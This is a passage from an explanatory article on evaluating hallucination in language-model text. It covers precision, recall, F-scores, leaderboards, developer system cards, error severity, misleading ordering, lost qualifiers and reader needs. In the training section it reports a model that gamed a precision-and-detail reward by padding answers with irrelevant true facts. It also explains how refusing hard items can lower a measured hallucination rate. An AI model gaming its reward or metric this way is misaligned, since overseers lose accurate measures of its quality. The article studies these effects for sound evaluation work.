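The same thing happened with English weather forecasts, which the models wrote from official records of temperature, wind, chance of rain and sky conditions. Grok had the highest precision of the five models (94.5%) but a recall of only 50.8%. DeepSeek had the lowest precision (86.4%) but a recall of 85.0%, which gave it the highest F1. In Portuguese, however, DeepSeek made the fewest claims per forecast and still had the lowest precision, so making fewer claims doesn't necessarily mean higher precision.

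### How strong the evidence is

Grok leads GPT-5.5 on precision in Portuguese by 0.1 percentage points. Grok's figure is based on roughly 900 claims, so its margin of error would be about two points even if the claims were independent, and the two models are effectively tied. Grok ranks last on F1, but also by a narrow margin, since five of the six models are within 0.04 of each other. The contrast between Claude and the other models is solid. Claude's precision is at least 3.5 points lower than any other model's, and its recall is at least 33 points higher.

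The English results don't show a general conflict between precision and recall. Claude and Grok had the two highest precision scores, while Grok ranked first on recall and Claude ranked third. The comparison is uneven because a content filter blocked 71 of the 207 English requests to Grok and DeepSeek. Santillana excluded the blocked requests, so these two models' English scores cover about two-thirds of the decisions.

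Low recall could simply mean that nobody asked for complete explanations. Santillana therefore repeated the English test with five of the models, without Claude, and told them to state every fact the data supported. Mean recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47. Santillana concludes that the prompt wasn't to blame for the low coverage, but the detailed results are strange:

| Model | Recall with the ordinary prompt | Recall when asked for every fact |
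|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.84 | 0.27 |

Most of the drop comes from Grok, which apparently conveyed a third as many facts when asked for all of them. A scoring fault may have caused this. Santillana warns that when the extractor hits a rate limit, a failed extraction can count as zero coverage, and that this briefly reversed a ranking before a rerun fixed it. Such failures would be more common later in a batch, and recall in the second column falls steadily in the order the paper lists the models. That may be a coincidence, but the experiment is too doubtful to settle whether a better prompt would raise recall.

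Santillana also checked the measure. GPT-5.5, as an independent judge, rated 120 explanations, and its ratings correlated at 0.55 with the automatic scores. A second extractor, DeepSeek-V3.2, ranked the systems in the same order as the first. A third, which looks for fixed patterns of words, gave a rank correlation of 0.80 for precision in English. However, no person checked the scores, and Gemini's English precision is 82.4% in the main results but 90.1% in the extractor comparison, which would move it from fourth place to first.

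The list of claim types also limits which errors the measure can detect. One model had to explain how a driver held off a rival for two laps. The record named only those two drivers and noted that the move had protected a teammate. The model said the teammate was Verstappen and that the move had affected the title fight. Neither claim fitted any of the eight types, so the extractor ignored both and the explanation got perfect precision. A model that adds a lot of commentary could therefore have a higher hallucination rate than its score indicates.

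### Combining precision and recall

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight. A weighted F-score lets the evaluator change that:

- Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

In the Fβ score, precision has a weight of 1 / (1 + β²) and recall has the rest. F1 sets β to 1. The other common choices are F2, which gives recall 80% of the weight, and F0.5, which gives precision 80%. On F0.5, output A still beats output B, by 0.68 to 0.56. Output B wins only if β is below one-third, which gives precision more than 90% of the weight.

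An F-score lets high recall make up for any number of invented facts. If that is unacceptable, the evaluator can set a minimum precision, exclude the systems that fall short and rank the others by recall. In the Portuguese test, this changes the winner:

| Rule | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Highest precision | Grok 4.3 (88.7%) | GPT-5.5 (88.6%) |
| Highest F1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.829) | GPT-5.5 (0.648) |
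| Highest F0.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.821) | GPT-5.5 (0.773) |
| Precision of at least 85%, then highest recall | GPT-5.5 (51.1%) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (49.5%) |
| Precision of at least 80%, then highest recall | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (84.4%) | GPT-5.5 (51.1%) |

Any of three models can come first with the same explanations, depending on how the evaluator compares them. Raising the minimum precision from 80% to 85% removes Claude, so the evaluator should choose the minimum before seeing the results. Requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to meet the minimum is also safer, because GPT-5.4-mini passes at exactly 85.0% but its true precision could easily be a point or two lower.

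A minimum precision suits texts that go straight to readers who can't check them, such as automatic travel alerts. F2 is better for a draft that an expert will compare with the source. The expert can delete an unsupported statement after looking it up, but has to read the whole source to notice an omission. For a nurse's handover notes, the rule could instead require a minimum recall of key facts and then pick the system with the lowest hallucination rate.

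If it isn't clear what weight to choose, it helps to estimate how much harm each error does. Suppose each race explanation had five listed facts, close to the average of 4.6 claims in Santillana's error-free template. In Portuguese, Claude would convey about 4.2 of them and Grok 2.3. The claim counts give about 2.2 unsupported claims per explanation for Claude and 0.5 for Grok. Choosing Claude therefore means 1.9 more facts and 1.7 more unsupported claims per explanation. Claude is the better choice only if an unsupported claim does no more harm than leaving out about 1.1 facts. That condition is much harder to meet than Claude's large lead on F1 suggests, because F1 compares shares rather than counts, and Claude makes nearly three times as many claims as Grok.

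The evaluator can also plot precision against recall and leave the choice to the reader. A system that is worse than another on both can't win under any sensible rule. In Portuguese, GPT-5.5 beats DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini on both, which leaves GPT-5.5, Claude and Grok, though Grok remains only because of a 0.1-point lead. A plot is the best format for a published comparison because readers have different uses in mind, but someone who has to choose one system still needs a rule.

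### What leaderboards and developers report

The best-known public ranking for faithfulness is the Hallucination Leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that sells retrieval and hallucination-detection software. Models summarize more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and sports, and Vectara's own detector scores each summary from 0 to 1. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, so it counts summaries instead of facts.

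Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate and reports an answer rate next to it. Its chart of the 25 best models includes only those with an answer rate of at least 95%, which works like the minimum precision above. A model can still lower its hallucination rate by refusing a few hard articles. If it would hallucinate in 10 of 100 summaries but refused to write five of those ten, its rate would fall from 10% to 5.3% (5 out of 95), and its 95% answer rate would still qualify it for the chart.

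The leaderboard also gives the average length of the summaries. The prompt limits them to 20% of the article's length but sets no minimum, so shorter summaries have an advantage, as they do under any rate per output. Readers can use the average length to spot this, but it can't replace recall, because two 100-word summaries can include very different shares of the key facts. When Vectara introduced the current set of articles, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%, and the newer and more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%, but these figures don't show which model's summaries included more of the key facts.

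Developers mostly report factuality instead in the system cards they publish with new models. OpenAI's chart for GPT-5, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, is unusually informative because it includes the number of correct claims. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes GPT-5-thinking as the successor to o3 and GPT-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
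|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |

Both new models made fewer errors, but they also made fewer correct claims, which error rates alone would not show. The chart doesn't include the number of incorrect claims per response, but the other figures imply roughly 1.1 for o3 and 0.3 for GPT-5-thinking. GPT-5-thinking is a clear improvement because it made about 0.8 fewer incorrect claims per response than o3 and half a correct claim fewer. GPT-5-main made 0.9 fewer correct claims than GPT-4o and only about 0.4 fewer incorrect ones. Whether it was better depends on how harmful the errors were and whether readers needed the missing claims.

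In two cards, OpenAI mentions only error rates when describing its hallucination tests. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) gives the share of claims with a factual error and the share of responses with at least one, for three sets of difficult prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates were about 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the share of responses with any error, and how often the model repeats an error that users had flagged in an earlier model's answer. These rates don't show whether a model became more accurate or just said less.

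The same cards do correct for length in HealthBench, which grades medical answers against lists of criteria. There the problem is the opposite, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for answers below that. GPT-5.6 Terra has the highest unadjusted score, 58.7, with an average of 2,285 characters, while GPT-6 Astra has 56.9 with an average of 1,760. After the adjustment, Astra leads by 58.3 to 57.0.

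Tests with short factual questions separate wrong answers from refusals. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that o4-mini answers 24% of the questions correctly, gets 75% wrong and declines 1%, while GPT-5-thinking-mini answers 22% correctly, gets 26% wrong and declines 52%. A ranking by correct answers puts o4-mini first, although it is right on only 24% of the questions it attempts, compared with 46% for GPT-5-thinking-mini. Counting only correct answers favors models that guess, while using precision alone favors models that decline to answer.

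Recent models can still score very differently on giving correct answers and on avoiding wrong ones. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 ranked first for correct answers on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, but 15th on a measure of how often a model declines instead of giving a wrong answer. It also ranked first on the overall index, which balances the two measures. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on the test than Opus 4.8, but that its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain. Anthropic describes a similar change in Claude Mythos 5.1, which declined fewer questions than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error.

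### Training models on the scores

A flawed score does more damage in training than in a ranking, because the model learns to exploit the flaw. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to give long answers to factual questions, using VeriScore to extract the claims and check them against the web. They first had the model write ten answers to each question and trained it on the most precise one. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

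They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers, a formula scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims, the formula is:

- Reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

The first part is close to precision, and the second rewards detail. W is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and preference count. If λ is 0.01, doubling the supported claims from 20 to 40 is equivalent to gaining 0.7 points of precision. If λ is 0.1, the same doubling is equivalent to gaining 6.7 points.

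The table shows averages over six sets of questions. The last column is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original's.

| What the reward included | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
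| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Chen and colleagues warn that rewarding precision alone can teach a model to write much shorter answers. That didn't happen here, as the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. This may be because the formula for the "precision" reward divides by T + 1, which favors answers with more correct claims. With no errors, an answer with one correct claim earns only 0.50, while one with ten earns 0.91.

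Rewarding precision and detail improved both measures, yet GPT-4o preferred the new answers only 36.9% of the time. The model had learned to add true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes is, it called him an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The reward for preference mostly solved this, and the version that Chen and colleagues present as their main result doesn't reward detail. They had no human ratings, so the evidence for usefulness comes entirely from GPT-4o.

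The digression would not have raised recall measured against a list of key facts about Wildes. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* uses a checklist of facts prepared before training and a penalty for long or repetitive answers.

Training can also take account of what the user wants. In *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking*, the adjustment that Liu and colleagues make to the total of completeness and conciseness is:

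- Adjusted score = completeness + conciseness − δ × penalty

The combined score is completeness plus conciseness, minus δ times a penalty. When the user wants balance, the penalty is the gap between the two scores. With δ at 0.5, a summary that scores 0.9 on completeness and 0.1 on conciseness gets 0.6, while one that scores 0.5 on both gets 1.0. When the user wants completeness, the penalty is conciseness minus completeness, so the first summary gets 1.4 and the second still gets 1.0.

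Santillana used the list of race facts to improve models in two ways. The first needs no training. A program gives the model a list of the claims the data contradicted and the facts the model left out, and the model revises its explanation. This raised GPT-5.4-mini's precision from 64.0% to 88.1%, measured with the pattern-matching extractor. Santillana doesn't give a corresponding figure for recall.

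The second was to train small models on explanations made by filling templates with race data. Qwen2.5-3B's F1 in English rose from 0.737 to 0.982, higher than the F1 of any of the large models. Its precision was 99.5% and its recall 96.8%, with only 5.6 claims per explanation, so high scores on both don't require a long text. But the templates state the same facts that the measure is designed to check, and the model learned to reproduce them. Santillana acknowledges that the real test is whether the model can explain decisions that don't fit a template.

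## What the three numbers do not show

Two outputs can have the same hallucination rate, precision and recall even when one is much more dangerous or misleading. The facts on a list normally count equally and separately toward these numbers, and the source is assumed to be correct. Extra labels on the facts can fill some of these gaps, but others depend on the whole text or on who reads it.

### Severity

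The hallucination rate does not measure how serious an error is. Suppose two hospital notes each contain 20 facts, and one fact in each is wrong. The first note gives a drug dose of 50 milligrams instead of 5, and the second gives the wrong room number. Both have a hallucination rate of 5%. A nurse will soon notice the wrong room but may give the wrong dose without realizing it.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had doctors grade errors by severity. The team works at the company Tortus AI and tested its own system for writing notes from primary care consultations. A language model wrote 450 notes in 18 experiments, each with 25 transcripts. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change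 the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Hallucinated sentences in the notes | Omitted sentences from the transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 191 of 12,999 (1.47%) | 1,712 of 49,590 (3.45%) |
| Share of errors that were major | 44% | 16.7% |
| Major errors as a share of all sentences | 0.65% | 0.58% |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The overall rate is more than twice as high for omissions as for hallucinations, but the rates of major errors are almost equal because hallucinations were much more likely to be major. However, the hallucination rate is per note sentence and the omission rate is per transcript sentence, and the transcripts had nearly four times as many sentences as the notes. The notes therefore had over three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations.

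These figures are based on counts of sentences. The omission rate isn't one minus recall, because the doctors marked a missing sentence as an omission only if it was clinically relevant, but the denominator includes every sentence in the transcript, even small talk. If half the sentences were relevant, the omission rate among those would double to 6.9%.

The severity of errors can change whether a new prompt is judged an improvement. In one comparison, a revised prompt reduced both major and minor omissions but slightly increased hallucinations, most of them minor. An evaluator who looked only at the hallucination rate would have rejected it. In another experiment, the model had to extract facts from the transcript before writing the note, and hallucinations rose from 9 to 54. The proportion that were major stayed about the same (4 of 9 before and 25 of 54 after), so the hallucination rate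 alone was enough to reject that change.

Average severity can hide the worst cases. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* reports that individual errors in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summaries of 100 emergency visits had a low potential for harm on average. But *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of AI in hospital paperwork, describes a pilot study in which 5.3% of 356 notes (about 19) had an error that could have caused serious or imminent harm.

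The simplest remedy is to have an expert mark each unsupported fact and each missed source fact as major or minor, and to report the major ones separately. A more detailed option is failure mode, effects and criticality analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by how likely they are and how much harm they could do. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to clinical text written by language models.

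Major errors are rare, so it takes a lot of text to measure them. At a rate of 0.65%, a sample of 1,000 sentences would contain six or seven on average, but could contain two or twelve by chance. Asgari and colleagues report that a better prompt cut major hallucinations by 75%, but a drop from four to one could easily be luck. The drop in major omissions, from 24 to 10, is more convincing.

### Importance of output facts

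An error also matters more when it is in the part of the answer the user asked for. If someone asks when the ferry got back, output A wrongly answers 11:15, but its precision is still 75% because most of its other facts are right.

Weights on source facts, like those that Jafari and colleagues use for recall, don't affect precision. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, therefore label the output facts. A language model is given the question and the list of claims, and marks each claim as vital, somewhat important or less important, regardless of whether it is correct. Vital precision is the share of vital claims that the evidence supports. For the question about the ferry's return, output A's only vital claim is wrong, so its vital precision is zero.

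To test this, they had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions and then make two altered versions of each answer. One version omits the most important piece of information and the other gets it wrong, with as few other changes as possible. For example, if the question asks which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the wrong version has "Sioux" instead of "Apache". The table shows results for questions with a single right answer. Recall is measured against a list of facts drawn from source documents.

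| | Original answer | Key information removed | Key information wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, all claims | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Precision, vital claims | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Recall, all facts | 27.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Recall, vital facts | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Answers with at least one unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |

A wrong answer to the question lowered ordinary precision by only 6 points, because a full response contained about 22 claims. It lowered vital precision by 24 points, because only four or five of those claims were vital. Removing the answer from the response did not change either kind of precision, so even with importance labels an evaluator needs recall to detect the omission.

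Flagging every answer with an unsupported vital claim caught 89.5% of the wrong answers, but it also flagged 45.0% of the original answers. Some of those originals may have contained real errors, but others were probably false alarms, since one mistake by the checker is enough to flag an answer.

The labels helped much less with open-ended requests such as biographies. There, a wrong key fact lowered ordinary precision by about 5 points and vital precision by 7. GPT-4o marked 11 of 29 claims as vital, and it isn't obvious whether a person's birthplace matters more than their job. GPT-4o wrote the answers, chose which information to alter, labeled the claims and checked them, so its labels may have matched its own alterations better than a reader's labels would.

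Wanner and colleagues suggest weighting claims as an alternative to counting only the vital ones, but they leave open where the weights should come from. Importance labels can't replace severity labels. In an answer about a patient's sore knee, a remark that the patient has no allergies isn't vital to the question but could be fatal if wrong.

### Misleading arrangement

Supported facts can still give a false account if they are in the wrong order. For example, a summary of the ferry report might say, "A tug towed the Alder, which carried 112 passengers and 9 crew, and its engine failed." The report supports all four facts, so precision is 100%. But the engine failed before the tow, and a reader would probably conclude that it failed during the tow or because of it.

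Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built MontageLie, a benchmark of such texts. Its sources are 1,303 television transcripts and works of literature, each with an accurate summary. GPT-4o mini split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a new summary by adding one event at a time as if it happened next. In one example, a man's violence led to a breakup, after which the woman went out with someone else. The shuffled version puts the outing first, so the outing seems to have provoked the violence.

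The shuffled summaries have four levels of difficulty, based on the share of event pairs that are in the wrong order. That share is 80% to 90% at the easiest level and 5% to 15% at the hardest. People reviewed 200 of these summaries and found that shuffling had changed the meaning of at least 96% at every level, and had kept the events themselves intact in at least 98%.

The scores below are the chance that a checker rates an accurate summary above a shuffled one, so guessing would score 50%.

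| Checker | Easiest level | Hardest level | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, fact by fact | 50.9% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 56.5% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, rating the whole summary | 68.8% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| DoveScore, facts and order | 69.1% | 57.9% | 65.3% |

FActScore was no better than guessing, even though it used the same model that scored 64.2% when it rated whole summaries. A stronger model wouldn't fix this, because FActScore checks each fact by itself and the individual facts are correct. Whole-summary ratings would probably improve with a stronger model, since the best current models are far more capable than the ones in this test.

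DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' own method. It separates events from descriptions, such as the number of passengers, and checks both against the source. It then compares the order of the supported events in the two texts. If E is the share of events that are supported, D is the same share for descriptions, O is one minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order, and α is the proportion of all facts that are events, the formula is:

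- DoveScore = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D

The sentence about the tow has two events and two descriptions, all supported. The only pair of events is in the wrong order, so O is zero and the DoveScore is 0.5 × 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.50. A text with its events in the right order but half its facts invented could get the same score, so it is better to report O separately from precision.

Besides reordering true statements, a writer can mislead by joining two of them with "because" or "despite". If the extractor lists the connection as a fact, such as "the tow caused the engine failure", the checker can reject it. Asgari and colleagues classified 20 of the 191 hallucinations in their study (10%) as errors about causes, so such mistakes also occur in texts that nobody designed to deceive. MontageLie is harder because its summaries mostly imply the false connections without stating them, so the extractor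 has no connection to list.

### Lost qualifiers

Leaving out that the injuries were minor lowers output A's recall by one source fact in ten, the same as leaving out the number of crew, and doesn't affect its precision. But a reader who learns that people needed treatment after an accident at sea may well think the injuries were serious.

A wrong qualifier is easier to detect than a missing one. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 sets of comments from 10 physicians who used AI summaries of patients' records. One summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as severe when it was moderate. According to the study, this error could lead a physician to choose the wrong treatment. A checker should mark "severe" as contradicted, but if the summary had omitted "moderate" instead, every fact in it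 could have been supported.

*Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* (Abolhasani, Ba and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible remedy from a different field, using a program that turns technical documents into a network of linked facts. Many statements in engineering manuals hold only in a certain operating mode or period, so the program attaches such conditions to each fact, along with any expressions of uncertainty. Abolhasani and colleagues didn't test it as a measure of faithfulness, but an evaluator could record the same details when listing source facts.

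In the ferry report, "minor" would become a qualifier of the treatment, leaving nine source facts. The checker would record whether the output conveys each fact and whether it keeps the fact's qualifiers. Output A conveys five of the nine facts (56%), but only four with their qualifiers (44%). The difference between the two recall figures is the share of source facts that the output conveys with a qualifier missing.

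That difference would also include harmless omissions. Leaving out "on 3 May" rarely misleads anyone reading on the same day, but leaving out "minor" might. Someone still has to decide which qualifiers change the reader's impression, preferably when choosing the key facts.

### Truth

Precision measures faithfulness, not factuality, so it can't reveal an error in the source. If the ferry had carried 121 passengers and the report's author had swapped two digits, output A's figure of 112 would still count as supported.

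FRANQ, a method for answers based on retrieved passages, treats the two questions separately. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, start from a basic rule of probability:

- P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true if faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true if unfaithful)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the passages support a claim. If they do, the claim has a 95% chance of being true, and if they don't, it has a 60% chance. Overall, the claim has a 63.5% chance of being true (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.6), although it has only a 10% chance of being faithful.

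FRANQ estimates P(faithful) with AlignScore, the checker in the table above. For long answers, it estimates the other two probabilities from how likely the language model was to write the claim, with the passages for faithful claims and without them for unfaithful ones. The idea is that an unsupported claim must come from what the model learned in training, so the probability the model gives the claim without the passages can help indicate whether it is right.

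To test the method, Fadeeva and colleagues had four small models answer 76 questions, each with three Wikipedia passages, and labeled every claim for faithfulness and truth. Between 54% and 65% of the claims were unfaithful, but only 5% to 6% were false. Of Llama 3B's claims, 62.6% were unfaithful, 5.8% were false and 3.1% could not be verified, so at least 53.7% were true but unfaithful.

The gap is unusually wide because the models were prompted to take about half their claims from their own knowledge. The share of false claims may also be too low, because people reviewed only the claims that GPT-4o with web search had already labeled false or unverifiable. In a sample of the claims it had labeled true, about 10% were not.

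FRANQ found false claims better than a faithfulness check alone, but still not well. For Llama 3B's long answers, it scored 0.14 on a measure where random flags would score about 0.06, while AlignScore, a faithfulness check, scored 0.075. FRANQ's main version came first for only two of the four models.

Fadeeva and colleagues also tested errors in the source, this time with short questions. They had GPT-4o put false dates, names or events into half of the retrieved passages, and adjusted FRANQ to rely on the model's own knowledge for faithful claims too. On a scale where zero is no better than chance, AlignScore scored −0.03 at separating true answers from false ones. A measure based on the model's own knowledge scored 0.41, and FRANQ scored 0.48.

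This works only if the model's training data covered the subject, and no model's training data will include how many people were on the Alder that morning. An evaluator who cares about truth therefore needs outside evidence, such as the ticket records, and should check a sample of the supported facts as well as the unsupported ones. Otherwise, the evaluator will miss errors copied from the source into the output.

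### The reader's need

Recall depends on which facts the reader needs. A passenger's relative might want to know when the ferry got back, whether anyone needed treatment and how bad the injuries were. Output A includes one of these three facts, so its recall for the relative is 33%. For a commuter who only wants to know about later sailings, its recall is 100%, because it includes that fact.

*Information Satisfaction* (Cachola, Walden and colleagues, 2026) tested whether measures like this can predict which summary a reader prefers. Twenty volunteers, including researchers, nurses and students, described their work and asked questions they wanted answered. For each question, a search tool found ten abstracts of research papers. Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.1 each summarized the abstracts twice, once when given the volunteer's description and once without it. The volunteers made 420 comparisons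 between pairs of summaries and could choose neither summary in a pair.

Cachola and colleagues estimate that readers would choose DeepSeek's personalized summaries over its general ones about 65% of the time, though the confidence interval only just excludes 50%.

They then compared the readers' choices with the choices implied by various automatic scores. Two of the scores adapt precision and recall to a particular reader:

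- Persona precision: the share of facts in the summary that a language model considers relevant to the reader
- Persona recall: the share of the reader's likely information needs, as listed by a language model, that the summary covers

The table shows agreement with the readers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, for two language models used as judges. Zero is what chance would produce.

| Score | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | Prometheus 7B as judge |
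|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Persona precision | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Persona recall | −0.09 | −0.15 |
| Overall rating | −0.10 | −0.04 |

The highest agreement for any score in the study was 0.17, for a measure based on question answering. FActScore's result isn't surprising, because it measures faithfulness, and two faithful summaries can differ greatly in usefulness. The failure of the two persona scores matters more, because Cachola and colleagues designed them for this purpose.

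Poor labels may be part of the reason. In a separate test, the team added up to five sentences from unrelated documents to a summary, one at a time. With Llama as the judge, persona precision never fell, although the added sentences should have been irrelevant to the reader. Both judges are also much weaker than current models, so a stronger judge might agree with readers more often.

Cachola and colleagues also see a problem with the approach itself. The persona scores depend on the assumptions that a model correctly predicts what a reader needs, that all those needs are equally important, and that a summary can meet each one independently. But a relative who already knows that the ferry is back gains nothing from the return time, and news of the injuries is more useful with the word "minor".

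### More labels or an overall rating

The gaps in severity, importance, qualifiers and truth are reasons to add labels to the facts rather than go back to a single overall rating. An evaluator can record each of these for an individual fact and then report, say, the rate of major hallucinations next to the ordinary rate. A single rating would hide these distinctions. It may also fail to capture a reader's needs, since overall ratings agreed with the volunteers no better than chance.

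The reply is weaker for how facts are arranged, where rating the whole summary worked much better than checking separate facts. Labels would have to apply to relationships between facts. Eight facts form 28 pairs and 20 facts form 190, and some impressions depend on three or more facts. DoveScore keeps this manageable by considering only the order of events, so it misses other false connections.

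The three numbers are least able to show how well a text meets its reader's needs. A relevance label gives each fact a fixed value, but how useful a fact is to a reader depends on what they already know and what else the text includes. More detailed labels could account for some of this, but the evaluator would have to ask each reader for the information, and it would be simpler to ask them which output they prefer.

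A person who judges the whole text can catch what the labels miss, as long as the evaluator asks specific questions and keeps the answers separate from the three numbers. Someone who knows the source should judge whether the output leaves a false impression, and only the intended reader can judge which of two outputs better meets their need. If readers prefer the output with lower recall, the evaluator can look for the reason in the fact lists, such as a key fact buried in the other output among details they didn't want.
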